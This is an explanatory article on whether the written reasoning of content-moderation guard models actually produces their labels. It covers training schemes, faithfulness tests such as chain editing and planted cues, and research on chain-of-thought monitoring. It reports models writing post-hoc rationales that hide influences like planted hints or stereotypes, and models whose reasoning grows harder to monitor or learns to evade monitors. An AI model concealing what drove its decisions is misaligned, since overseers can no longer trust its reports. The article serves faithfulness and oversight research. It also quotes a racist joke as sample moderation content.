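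One of GPT-3.5's explanations in HARE shows how a doubtful reason can pass the filter. The post is a joke that white people own pets because they can't own people anymore. According to the annotators, it implies that Black people are inferior or should be slaves. GPT-3.5 also labelled the joke offensive and mentioned that it makes light of slavery, but the first reason it gave was "a harmful stereotype about white people". Because the label is correct, the filter would not remove this explanation.

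A student model can't distinguish sound traces from justifications, so it learns to write both. It may also learn to choose the label before reasoning. A writer who already knows the label may favor it from the first sentence, such as "The user is trying to disguise a harmful request." To reproduce that sentence, the student has to determine that the request is harmful before it has written any reasoning, and the remaining steps only have to be consistent with that decision.

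Such traces can still be useful. A teacher that has been told a comment is toxic may notice a pun it would otherwise have missed, and its explanation may help the student recognise similar puns. The filter also removes any trace in which a misreading led to the wrong label. But a student whose F1 improves after this training may have learned to reason better, or to guess labels better and justify them.

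### Rewarding a model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied it to three of Meta's moderation tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. With a few hundred examples, it often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. Needing fewer examples helps because Meta takes a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week.

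The prompt contains instructions, the policy and the content. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and three of four answers are correct. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training then makes the correct answers, including their reasoning, more likely. All three receive the same 0.58, even if one misquotes the policy and another contains hardly any reasoning.

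When Meta's researchers rewarded the label in this way, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The model eventually wrote an almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". Automated checks found fewer factual errors as training went on, mainly because shorter answers contain fewer claims. Supervised training beforehand kept the reasoning well organised, but errors about the policy became more common.

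Liu and colleagues at Meta conclude that the model increasingly wrote post-hoc rationales to fit the label, but their evidence is indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the answers and judged their "faithfulness", meaning how well they followed the instructions, and their "factuality", meaning whether they stuck to the policy's content. Reading the answers can't show whether the model had chosen the label before writing its reasons.

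To improve the reasoning, they gave equal weight to four rewards:

reward = ¼ label + ¼ format + ¼ length + ¼ rubric

The format reward requires reasoning and a final answer in the expected layout, and the length reward favours reasoning within a target range. The rubric reward uses a judge model or human annotations to check the reasoning against questions about the task, such as whether it correctly compares two profile pictures. Together, these three rewards can count for more than a correct label. If each reward runs from 0 to 1, an answer with the wrong label but full marks on all three scores 0.75, while one with the correct label and format but almost no reasoning scores 0.5.

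Even so, the labels improved. On one task, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.49 with the label and format rewards, the same with the length reward added, and 0.61 with all four rewards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding scores were 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. The test was small, so the margins of error were wide. For Qwen3-8B, the range was 0.38–0.60 with the first three rewards and 0.51–0.71 with all four.

Liu and colleagues note that moderation has no "safety compiler" to check a chain of thought the way a compiler checks code. They use a judge model instead, but it can give the highest score to a comparison of profile pictures that had no effect on the label.

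Reinforcement learning may also improve scores more than it improves reasoning ability. On another task, it raised the share of correct answers on a single attempt from 72% to 82%. But even before this training, the model could often produce a correct answer with enough attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that training mostly made the model more consistent in choosing answers it could already give.

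### When explaining first lowers accuracy

Reasoning before the label often made models less accurate on hateful memes, which combine a picture with text, though it should improve accuracy if it helps a model decide. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models that gave only a label with models that had to explain first. The table gives F1 in percent for the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three sets of memes.

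| Training and output | HatefulMemes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, label only | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised, explanation first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Preference training, explanation first | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| GRPO, explanation first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explanation first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

In the second row, the training examples contained only labels, and Mei and colleagues had the model explain before giving a label only at test time. Training on explanations the model had written itself gave even worse results.

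Mei and colleagues give two reasons for the lower scores. The explanations often identified the wrong target or rule, which misled the model, and a reward for a yes-or-no label contains too little information to correct such mistakes. The first reason implies that the explanations affected the labels, since they could not otherwise have misled the model.

ExPO-HM imitates the training of human moderators, who study a manual and practise on detailed categories before they make yes-or-no decisions. The model first receives supervised training with a policy manual in its prompt and learns to name the type of attack or the group attacked. The first half of the reinforcement learning that follows uses only these detailed categories, and the second half mixes them equally with yes-or-no decisions. In an earlier test, training in this order increased the average answer length from 28 to 52 tokens.

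Human-written explanations were less useful than the manual for the first stage of training. After full training, a model that started with the explanations had an F1 of 79.2% on HatefulMemes, compared with 81.1% for one that started with the manual. Mei and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between the human explanations and what the model would write itself.

They also added a reward based on how certain the model is of its label once it has written the explanation. They measure its uncertainty as conditional decision entropy. For a yes-or-no label, where p is the probability of "yes":

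H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy H is 0.69 when both labels are equally likely and about 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. A correct label adds up to 0.2 to the reward. With natural logarithms, it adds the full 0.2 if the label's probability is above roughly 98% and nothing if it is below 80%. A wrong label subtracts 0.05 if the model was very certain but adds 0.2 if it was uncertain. Without this reward, F1 on HatefulMemes was 78.4% instead of 81.1%.

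Mei and colleagues treat low entropy in the model's label prediction as a sign of good reasoning, because a good explanation should lead to a clear decision. But the model still receives the meme as input when it predicts the label. If the meme alone makes the model certain, entropy will be low regardless of the explanation. Entropy will also be low if the explanation simply ends with "so this meme is hateful." To measure the explanation's contribution, they would have to compare the model's certainty with and without it.

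The reward made the model only slightly less certain when it was wrong than when it was right. Average entropy was 0.048 for wrong labels and 0.019 for correct ones. Even an entropy of 0.048 corresponds to a probability of about 99%, so a moderator could not rely on the model's uncertainty to spot its mistakes.

Human readers rated ExPO-HM's explanations 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for those from ordinary GRPO. They also found that ExPO-HM's label followed logically from its explanation in every case, though GRPO's already did in 96% of cases. A model can achieve this consistency by writing explanations that support a label it has already chosen.

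### Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on whether content broke a policy. OpenAI did not reward the wording of the reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard.

Developers supply the policy at run time, so the model has to apply rules that may not have been in its training. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test that requires correct labels under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model OpenAI built it from, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Such scores are low partly because one wrong label is enough to fail. A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 47%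 of the time.

OpenAI did not directly optimise the chain of thought, and it refers to a position paper it signed with other labs on keeping such reasoning useful for monitoring. Rewarding reasoning that looks good, as Meta's rubric does, could teach a model to write such reasoning regardless of what led to its label. Without such a reward, however, training does not directly correct reasoning that misstates the policy, and OpenAI warns developers that such misstatements can occur.

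Training may still have shaped the reasoning indirectly. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard the same way as Safety Reasoner, rewarding correct labels also reinforced the reasoning that came before them. In Meta's experiment, that kind of reward was enough to make the reasoning almost disappear.

### Rewarding reasoning that changes the verdict

*AdaGuard* describes how the bank Capital One trained its guard model on reasoning traces that a second model had checked. Gemma-4-31B wrote the reasoning and the verdict, and GPT-OSS-120B scored them from 1 to 5 on criteria such as logic, respect for the policy's boundaries and correctness of the verdict. A score of at least 4 counted as a pass. A human annotator independently scored 82 traces and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's pass-or-fail decisions in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

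This filter can reject a trace that reaches the correct verdict but misquotes a rule, which a filter based only on labels would accept. But language models produce both the reference verdicts and the checks. A trace can still pass if both models miss the same pun, or if the first model writes a good argument for a verdict it had already reached.

In the reinforcement learning stage, Capital One tested whether the reasoning mattered. Whenever AdaGuard reasoned about a policy, it also gave a verdict on the same input and policy without reasoning. The reward depended on both verdicts.

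| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Correct | Correct (hard case) | 1.0 |
| Correct | Correct (easy case) | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Correct | −1.25 |

A judge model also rated the reasoning, and its rating scaled the reward. When the reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict, the best rating raised the reward from 1.5 to 2.25 and the worst lowered it to 0.75. A high rating could not reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or increase the reward when the verdict would have been correct without the reasoning.

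Toward the end of training, when the Gemma version of AdaGuard used reasoning, it changed about 23% of verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the remaining 60% were the same with and without reasoning. The model therefore did not need its written reasons to reach most of these verdicts.

The 40% of verdicts that changed are better evidence of a link between the reasoning and the verdict, but some may have changed by chance, because the model's output is partly random. Even if writing the reasoning did change a verdict, the cause may have been the extra computation that comes with generating more tokens, rather than the stated reasons. Capital One would have to alter the reasons one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

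The reward made the model more selective. Without it, AdaGuard soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With the reward and the judge's rating, it reasoned about only 37% of them and had almost the same F1, about 80%. Reasoning helped mainly with hard cases, where it raised the Gemma version's F1 by 7 to 9 points even before reinforcement learning.

### Reasons on request

Other guard models write reasons only when a developer asks for them. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that judges text and images in 12 languages. A switch in the prompt determines whether the model gives a label directly or reasons first. For its human-labelled examples with images, NVIDIA had a large Qwen model write the reasoning and a smaller one shorten it. Shorter reasoning saves time, but it may leave out steps the large model needed to reach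 its label.

Singh and colleagues tested Nemotron on nine kinds of custom policy, and its average F1 was 0.85 with or without reasoning. In a video-game scenario, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 with reasoning, but in a film scenario it fell from 0.86 to 0.73. They recommend labels without reasoning for screening content quickly, and reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

An auditor who follows this advice will get the reasons from a second run. The first run, which decided whether to block the content, contained no written reasoning, and the second may give a different label. For instance, if the model wrongly blocked a message under the film policy, the auditor might get a sensible explanation of why the message is allowed and learn nothing about why the model blocked it.

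## How can one test whether a rationale produced the label?

An auditor who has the reasoning from the run that blocked a message still needs evidence that the reasoning affected the decision. Reading the text can't provide it, so researchers change something and check whether the label changes. Let x be the post along with the policy and instructions, r the reasoning, and y the label. The simplest test compares two probabilities:

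p(y | x) and p(y | x, r)

One test compares the probability of the label when the model answers directly with its probability after the reasoning. Suppose a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.35 directly and 0.97 after its chain of thought, an increase of 0.62. If the direct probability had been 0.95, the chain would have raised it by only 0.02, and the model wouldn't have needed the chain to reach this label.

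Neither result shows whether the stated reasons are faithful. In the first case, the whole increase may come from one loaded phrase or from a final sentence that states the label. In the second, the model may have used the chain even though it would have reached the same label without it. Researchers therefore make narrower changes to the post or the reasoning. For a post-hoc rationale, they can only test whether the factors it names influenced the label.

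### Removing the highlighted words

Highlighted words are the easiest rationale to test, because researchers can delete them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the words)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | the words alone)

In an invented example, a model gives the comment "Only an idiot would trust this mayor" a 0.92 probability of being toxic, and the highlight is "idiot". Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the label depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are nearly enough to produce the label.

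The two measures can disagree. If the comment also called the mayor a clown, deleting "idiot" might lower the probability by only 0.02, since the second insult would be enough for the label. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero even though the word influenced the model. Deletion also leaves broken text such as "Only an would trust this mayor", so the model may be reacting to the odd grammar.

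*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports a deletion test on four language models. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether news articles contained signs of forced labour. Brandl and Eberle then masked one of three sets of words: those human annotators had highlighted, those the model itself had listed, or those that scored highest in layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network to the input. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Overall, the three sets were about equally faithful.

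The human annotators had no access to the models, so a model's list can do well on this test without reflecting the model's own processing. It may contain the words any reader would pick. On English reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately with the annotators about which words mattered, but neither the models nor the annotators agreed more than slightly with relevance propagation. Quite different sets of words can therefore score about the same.

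The length of the highlight also matters, because one that covers most of a post will usually score well on both measures but explain very little. Before Brandl and Eberle set a limit, the models listed about 80% of the words in a review, compared with roughly 30% for the annotators. Relevance propagation also showed that the most influential words were often in the instructions, for example in the definition of a category. In moderation, those words would be part of the policy, so a highlight confined to the post can't include them.

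### Contradicting an explanation

Deleting words can't test an explanation when the reason it gives isn't stated in the text. A model might correctly explain that "let's donate a boat for them to go home" is hostile because the offer is insincere, but no word in the sentence means "insincere". *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the opposite of the explanation to the input. The paper argues that if the explanation is faithful, contradicting it should change the prediction.

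Their example is a question about whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A language model writes the opposite, "similar poles pull each other closer", and the first model receives the question again with this statement in front of it. Now it answers yes. With E for the explanation and ¬E for its opposite, the score is:

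S = p(y | x) − p(y | x, ¬E)

Chuang and colleagues also use the score to improve explanations. They give the model that writes them its earlier attempts and scores, and have it write a higher-scoring one, for up to 20 rounds or until the contradiction changes the answer. In the 2024 version of *FaithLM*, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 explained the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, on three datasets covering common sense, reading comprehension, and cause and effect. The final explanations scored higher than ordinary self-explanations and chains of thought on all three. For the common-sense questions, the researchers also compared explanations with human-written ones, and the final explanations were the most similar. The published version also reports consistent gains.

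A changed answer shows that the contradiction was persuasive, but this may not mean that the explanation was faithful. Someone who is told that similar poles attract will answer yes whether or not they had been thinking about poles before. Searching for high-scoring explanations makes this problem worse because it favours those whose contradictions are persuasive. The model that writes the explanations is also different from the one that gives the answers, and it works only from that model's inputs and outputs.

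The test could rank a false explanation of a toxicity label above a true one. Suppose a model labeled "Stop confusing liberals with facts" toxic only because it contains the word "liberals". The opposite of the true explanation is "this comment does not contain the word 'liberals'", which the comment plainly contradicts, so the model may ignore it. The opposite of a false but plausible explanation is "this comment does not belittle anyone's intelligence". If the model accepts that statement, it may change its label to non-toxic, and the false explanation would get the higher score.

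Chuang and colleagues support the score with a theoretical analysis, but their three datasets don't include moderation. A useful control would be to contradict reasons the model never gave, such as "the comment is meant to shut down debate". If the label changed just as often, the score would not be specific to the explanation. The opposites also need checking, because classifiers that compared a sample of explanations with their supposed opposites detected a contradiction in at most 86% of cases on one dataset and 82% on another.

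### Editing a chain of thought

Researchers can edit a model's chain of thought and then let the model finish. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard set of edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

One test cuts the chain of reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. Suppose the model writes this chain about a comment on liberals: "The speaker wants someone to stop giving liberals facts. This implies that liberals cannot handle facts. That insults a group." If the model already gives "toxic" a probability of 0.95 after the first sentence, the other two had almost no effect. If the probability climbs from 0.40 to 0.70 to 0.95 as sentences are added, each sentence contributed something.

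The second edit inserts a mistake and has the model continue from there. In one of Lanham and colleagues' questions, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct option. After another model changed 24% to 20%, the result was 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model wrongly chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written calculation. In the chain about liberals, one could replace the second sentence with "This implies that the facts are confusing for everyone" and see whether the model still ends with "toxic".

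The table shows results for five of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer with the edited chain as with the full one, for edits at each point in the chain. The score is the area above this curve. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the model relied more on the chain.

| Questions | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
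|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. How much the model relied on the chain was also largely unrelated to how much the chain helped. On the logic questions, the model used its reasoning a good deal but gained one percentage point of accuracy, so an improvement in F1 can't serve as a test of faithfulness.

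When a mistake is inserted into a step-by-step explanation, an unchanged label is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may have used the explanation but corrected the mistake without saying so. With only two labels, a model that ignored the explanation and guessed would also match the original label about half the time, so researchers should compare probabilities as well as labels.

Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a chain contains information that readers can't see, since a model might use punctuation or word choice as a code. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, then let the original model write the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a code. They didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the model would repeat it.

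That last sentence also causes a problem for the most drastic edit, which replaces the chain with a different one. For example, one could pair the comment about liberals with reasoning that ends "This is a joke about an argument, so it is not toxic." If the model then answers "non-toxic", it may have followed the argument or copied the verdict. Removing the verdict from the borrowed chain makes the test fairer. Using a chain from an unrelated post would show whether the reasoning has to fit the post to affect the label.

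Lanham and colleagues replaced the model's chains of reasoning with rows of dots, which give it extra tokens, and so extra computation, without any reasons. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of a chain for that model. The same control could test whether extra computation explains why AdaGuard, Capital One's guard model, often gave different verdicts with and without reasoning.

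All these edits show how the model responds when its chain of reasoning is changed. Lanham and colleagues designed each edit to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, so a chain that passes every test may still be unfaithful in another way. They acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check their results against. Other researchers look for the label in a model's internal activations before it has written any reasons.

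### Planting a hidden influence

A chain can pass these tests and still omit something that affected the label. To detect an omission, researchers add or change a feature of the input and, if the label changes, check whether the rationale mentions that feature. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using prompts with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe the result, the model's answers followed the bias, while its chains gave other reasons and never referred to the examples.

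Turpin and colleagues also adapted a set of questions about social bias. Each describes two people or groups who differ in one respect, such as age or religion, and asks something that can't be determined from the description. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which reuses the 2,592 questions, notes that models rely on stereotypes to answer them without mentioning this in their explanations.

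In a hypothetical test, a researcher takes 100 harmless comments that a model labels non-toxic and adds the line "Several users have reported this comment" to each prompt. The model then labels 12 of them toxic. Of the 12 rationales, 3 mention the reports and 9 refer only to the comment's tone or content. The rationales therefore mention the cause in 25% of the changed cases. With only 12 cases, the margin of error is wide, from about 5% to 57%.

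The test does not show that the other 88 rationales are faithful. In some of those cases, the added line may have raised the probability of "toxic" from 0.10 to 0.45, a strong influence but not enough to change the label.

Some of the 12 changes may also be due to chance. If a model labels a comment non-toxic 90% of the time, two runs on identical input will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The researcher should therefore run the original prompts again to estimate how many labels change by chance. If 4 labels change without the added line, only about 8 of the 12 changes are due to it. If the 3 rationales that mention the reports are among those 8, the share that mention them rises from 25% to 38%. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter that makes estimates from such tests less sensitive to cases that are mostly noise.

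Later studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, applied the test to models trained to reason. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of planted cue. When a cue changed the answer, the explanations from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mentioned it 59% of the time for one kind, between 6% and 34% for five others, and never for the last. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason in this way, never exceeded 7%. R1 was clearly better, but its explanations usually omitted the cue for six of the seven kinds.

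R1's explanations also mentioned cues that had not changed its answer. One kind of cue had changed only 39% of the answers that mentioned it, and another only 11%. A rationale that mentions user reports is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the reports changed the label.

Planted cues reveal only the influences that researchers think to plant. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead take the concepts already in a question and compare those that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. They found explanations that hid social bias, and explanations of medical answers that were misleading about which evidence had influenced those answers. In moderation, one such test could cover the speaker, target and tone of a post.

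Another test, which needs no planted cue, is to check whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures faithfulness by how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of what the model will do with related inputs. If a model explains that the comment about liberals belittles people for their political views, an observer would expect it to label "Stop confusing conservatives with facts" toxic too. If the model doesn't, the explanation was misleading. The result depends on which related inputs the researcher chooses. A comment about football, for example, would not have exposed the difference.

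### Why toxic posts are hard to edit

Most of these tests need an edit that changes one feature and leaves everything else alone. This is simple when the feature is a line about user reports but much harder when it is the meaning of a post. For example, deleting "liberals" from the comment leaves "Stop confusing with facts". The edit removes both the word itself and the target of the insult, so if the label changes, either could be the reason.

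Two edits together can distinguish the explanations. One keeps the insult and drops the word, and the other does the reverse. The table shows the labels expected under each explanation.

| Invented comment | If the word "liberals" causes the label | If the insult to someone's intelligence causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop confusing liberals with facts. | Toxic | Toxic |
| Stop confusing my brother with facts. | Non-toxic | Toxic |
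| Thank you for giving liberals the facts. | Toxic | Non-toxic |

Even these edits are imperfect. Teasing a brother is milder than mocking millions of voters, so a model that does react to insults might reasonably let the second comment pass. The third could be sarcastic. Before using such pairs, researchers need people to judge whether each edit made the intended change, but annotators often disagree about this kind of comment.

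Rationales for implied abuse are even harder to test, because the meaning may depend on one word and on background knowledge. The joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton" stops working if "dark" becomes "dry". A model that responds only to the word and a model that understands the reference to slavery would both probably change the label, so the edit would do little to distinguish them. Identity swaps, which replace one group with another, can also change the historical context a remark depends on.

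Automated editing adds errors. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, the language model that edited the social-bias questions often confused which answer referred to which person. Calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" made the measurements more valid. Unlike those questions, which follow a fixed pattern, online comments contain slang, irony and references to earlier messages.

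### Reasoning that is used but incomplete

Suppose the line about user reports leads a model to write "The speaker is mocking liberals", which then leads it to choose the label "toxic". Without the line, the model would have written "The speaker is joking" and chosen "non-toxic". The chain passes Lanham and colleagues' tests because editing it would change the label, but it fails the hidden-influence test because it never mentions the reports.

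Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a planted hint. They ran other tests on chains that had left the hint out. In one, adapted from Lanham and colleagues, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these chains counted as faithful under other tests. Models also mentioned the hint far more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

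These results are a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the stated reasoning had no effect on the label. But the dots test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows only that the chain affected the answer, and it would count a chain of false but influential reasons as faithful. In moderation, some omissions matter more than others. A user who appeals needs to know if reports from other users changed the decision, but not every word that influenced it.

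One can also test separately whether an explanation supports its label. Zhao and Daumé measured how strongly a free-text explanation counts for or against a prediction, and found that over 62% of model-written explanations lacked this consistency. An explanation that doesn't support the label is a poor account of it, but support alone, as with ExPO-HM's explanations, doesn't make an explanation faithful.

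### What newer models change

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. In a further experiment with sums, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This is likely because a model that can already find the answer has less need for written steps.

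A model is harder to oversee by reading its reasoning if it can solve problems without writing the reasoning down, or if it can control what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined both abilities. The first improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

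draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of unreleased models also show several of the properties that make monitoring possible weakening.

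Training may partly restore chains of reasoning that have become less revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output, without needing labels or a second model to judge the reasoning. It improved monitoring in all three models whose chains had become less revealing, for example because training had compressed them or taught the model to evade a monitor. In ordinary models, it made the chains more relevant to the final answer. However, a chain can be informative just by announcing the verdict early, so a moderation model trained this way would still need to be tested on edited chains.

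None of these studies measured toxicity labels. But a capable model can often label a short comment without writing out any steps, much as the 175-billion-parameter model answered easy science questions. Developers should therefore expect many chains of thought in moderation to have little effect on the label, and should repeat the tests for every new model.

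## Is the label settled before the reasoning is written?

Developers can train a guard model to write reasons even for messages it could label without them. Its chain of thought may then only justify a label it has already reached. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) removed the reasoning from guard models' training to see whether their labels got worse, and looked for signs that the models reached a label before writing their reasons.

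### Removing only the reasoning

GuardReasoner's training data suit this comparison because each of the 127,465 examples has both labels and a reasoning trace. Na trained one copy of a model to write the trace and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both started from the same base model and trained for one pass over the same examples with the same settings. Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of reasoning from differences in model size, data or training method.

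Na trained every version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 13 public test sets. The scores below are averages over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

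For Llama, the gap of 0.07 points is well within the variation between training runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence. In training, T5 always continues from a correct trace, while in use it continues from its own text, where early mistakes can lead to a wrong label.

ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads the whole text in one pass and outputs a score for each label, so it can't write reasons. Na released the trained version as LeanGuard, and it scored higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50). It also needs about a hundredth of the computation, because a reasoning guard has to run once for every token it writes. However, ModernBERT is newer than Llama-3.2, so Na concludes only that a small encoder is good enough for this task. Only the comparison between the two copies of Llama isolates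 the effect of reasoning.

LeanGuard was also robust to labeling errors, losing only 0.81 points of F1 for each 10% of training labels that Na deliberately corrupted. Na compared it with a T5 that also gave only labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning makes a guard model more or less robust to such errors.

### Equal scores can hide different labels

Reasoning may determine some labels even if it doesn't improve accuracy overall. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts, and its reasoning corrects 80 wrong labels but makes 80 right ones wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the reasoning has changed 160 labels. Capital One's AdaGuard came fairly close to this pattern, with reasoning that corrected many verdicts and made many others wrong.

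Training on written reasoning can also improve a model's labels even when the model doesn't write any out while labeling. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data in which half the examples included reasoning and half had only labels. A marker in the prompt specified whether to include reasoning in the answer. On standard safety tests, the model's F1 was 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without it, compared with 0.832 for a model trained on labels alone. The reasoning in the training data seems to have helped, but written reasoning can't have caused the labels in runs where the model wrote none.

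The two questions therefore need separate evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which covers nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, similarly concludes that a trace can improve accuracy without revealing when the model formed its answer.

Na also argues on theoretical grounds that the chain can't contain information about the correct label that the post lacks, because the model generates the chain from the post. But Na accepts that a chain could still make the label easier to work out, just as writing out a long multiplication makes the product easier to find without adding information to the two numbers. Only an experiment can show whether this happens in moderation.

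### Sampling the chain again

A model's output is partly random, so the model can write a different chain of thought each time it receives the same post. Na had the reasoning guard write several chains for each input and took a majority vote of their verdicts, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of another reasoning guard's verdicts on text changed over five new chains. Longer chains were no more likely to end in a correct verdict.

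A model's first-glance label is the one it would give from the post alone. Na argues that if the label after reasoning matches the first-glance label at least 95% of the time, then reasoning can correct a mistaken first-glance label in at most 5% of cases. This follows, but resampling doesn't measure that match. It compares the verdict after one chain of reasoning with the verdicts after other chains, and none of these is the first-glance label. If every chain overturned the same mistaken first-glance label, resampling would change no verdicts, even though the model needed the reasoning to correct its mistake.

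A majority vote also hides some disagreement. If each chain about a borderline comment has a 70% chance of ending in "harmful", a majority of five chains will end in "harmful" 84% of the time.

A more direct test is to have one model answer both with and without reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without reasoning, the model wrongly labelled 1,095 harmless texts unsafe. With reasoning, it labelled 705 of these (64%) correctly and raised only 63 new false alarms. Some of the changes may be due to the prompt, which was also different when it asked for reasoning. Even so, this many corrections show that the model had not settled all its labels in advance.

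Resampling can reveal more if researchers keep part of the chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a method that fixes the reasoning up to a certain sentence and repeatedly regenerates the rest. For the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts", one could keep the sentence "This implies that liberals cannot handle facts" and count how often the model goes on to answer "toxic". One would then repeat the count for chains in which that idea never appears. The difference would measure how much this reason contributes to the label, which a vote over complete chains can't measure.

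### Reading the label from the model's activations

Na's other test uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at every token. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting one fact from these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

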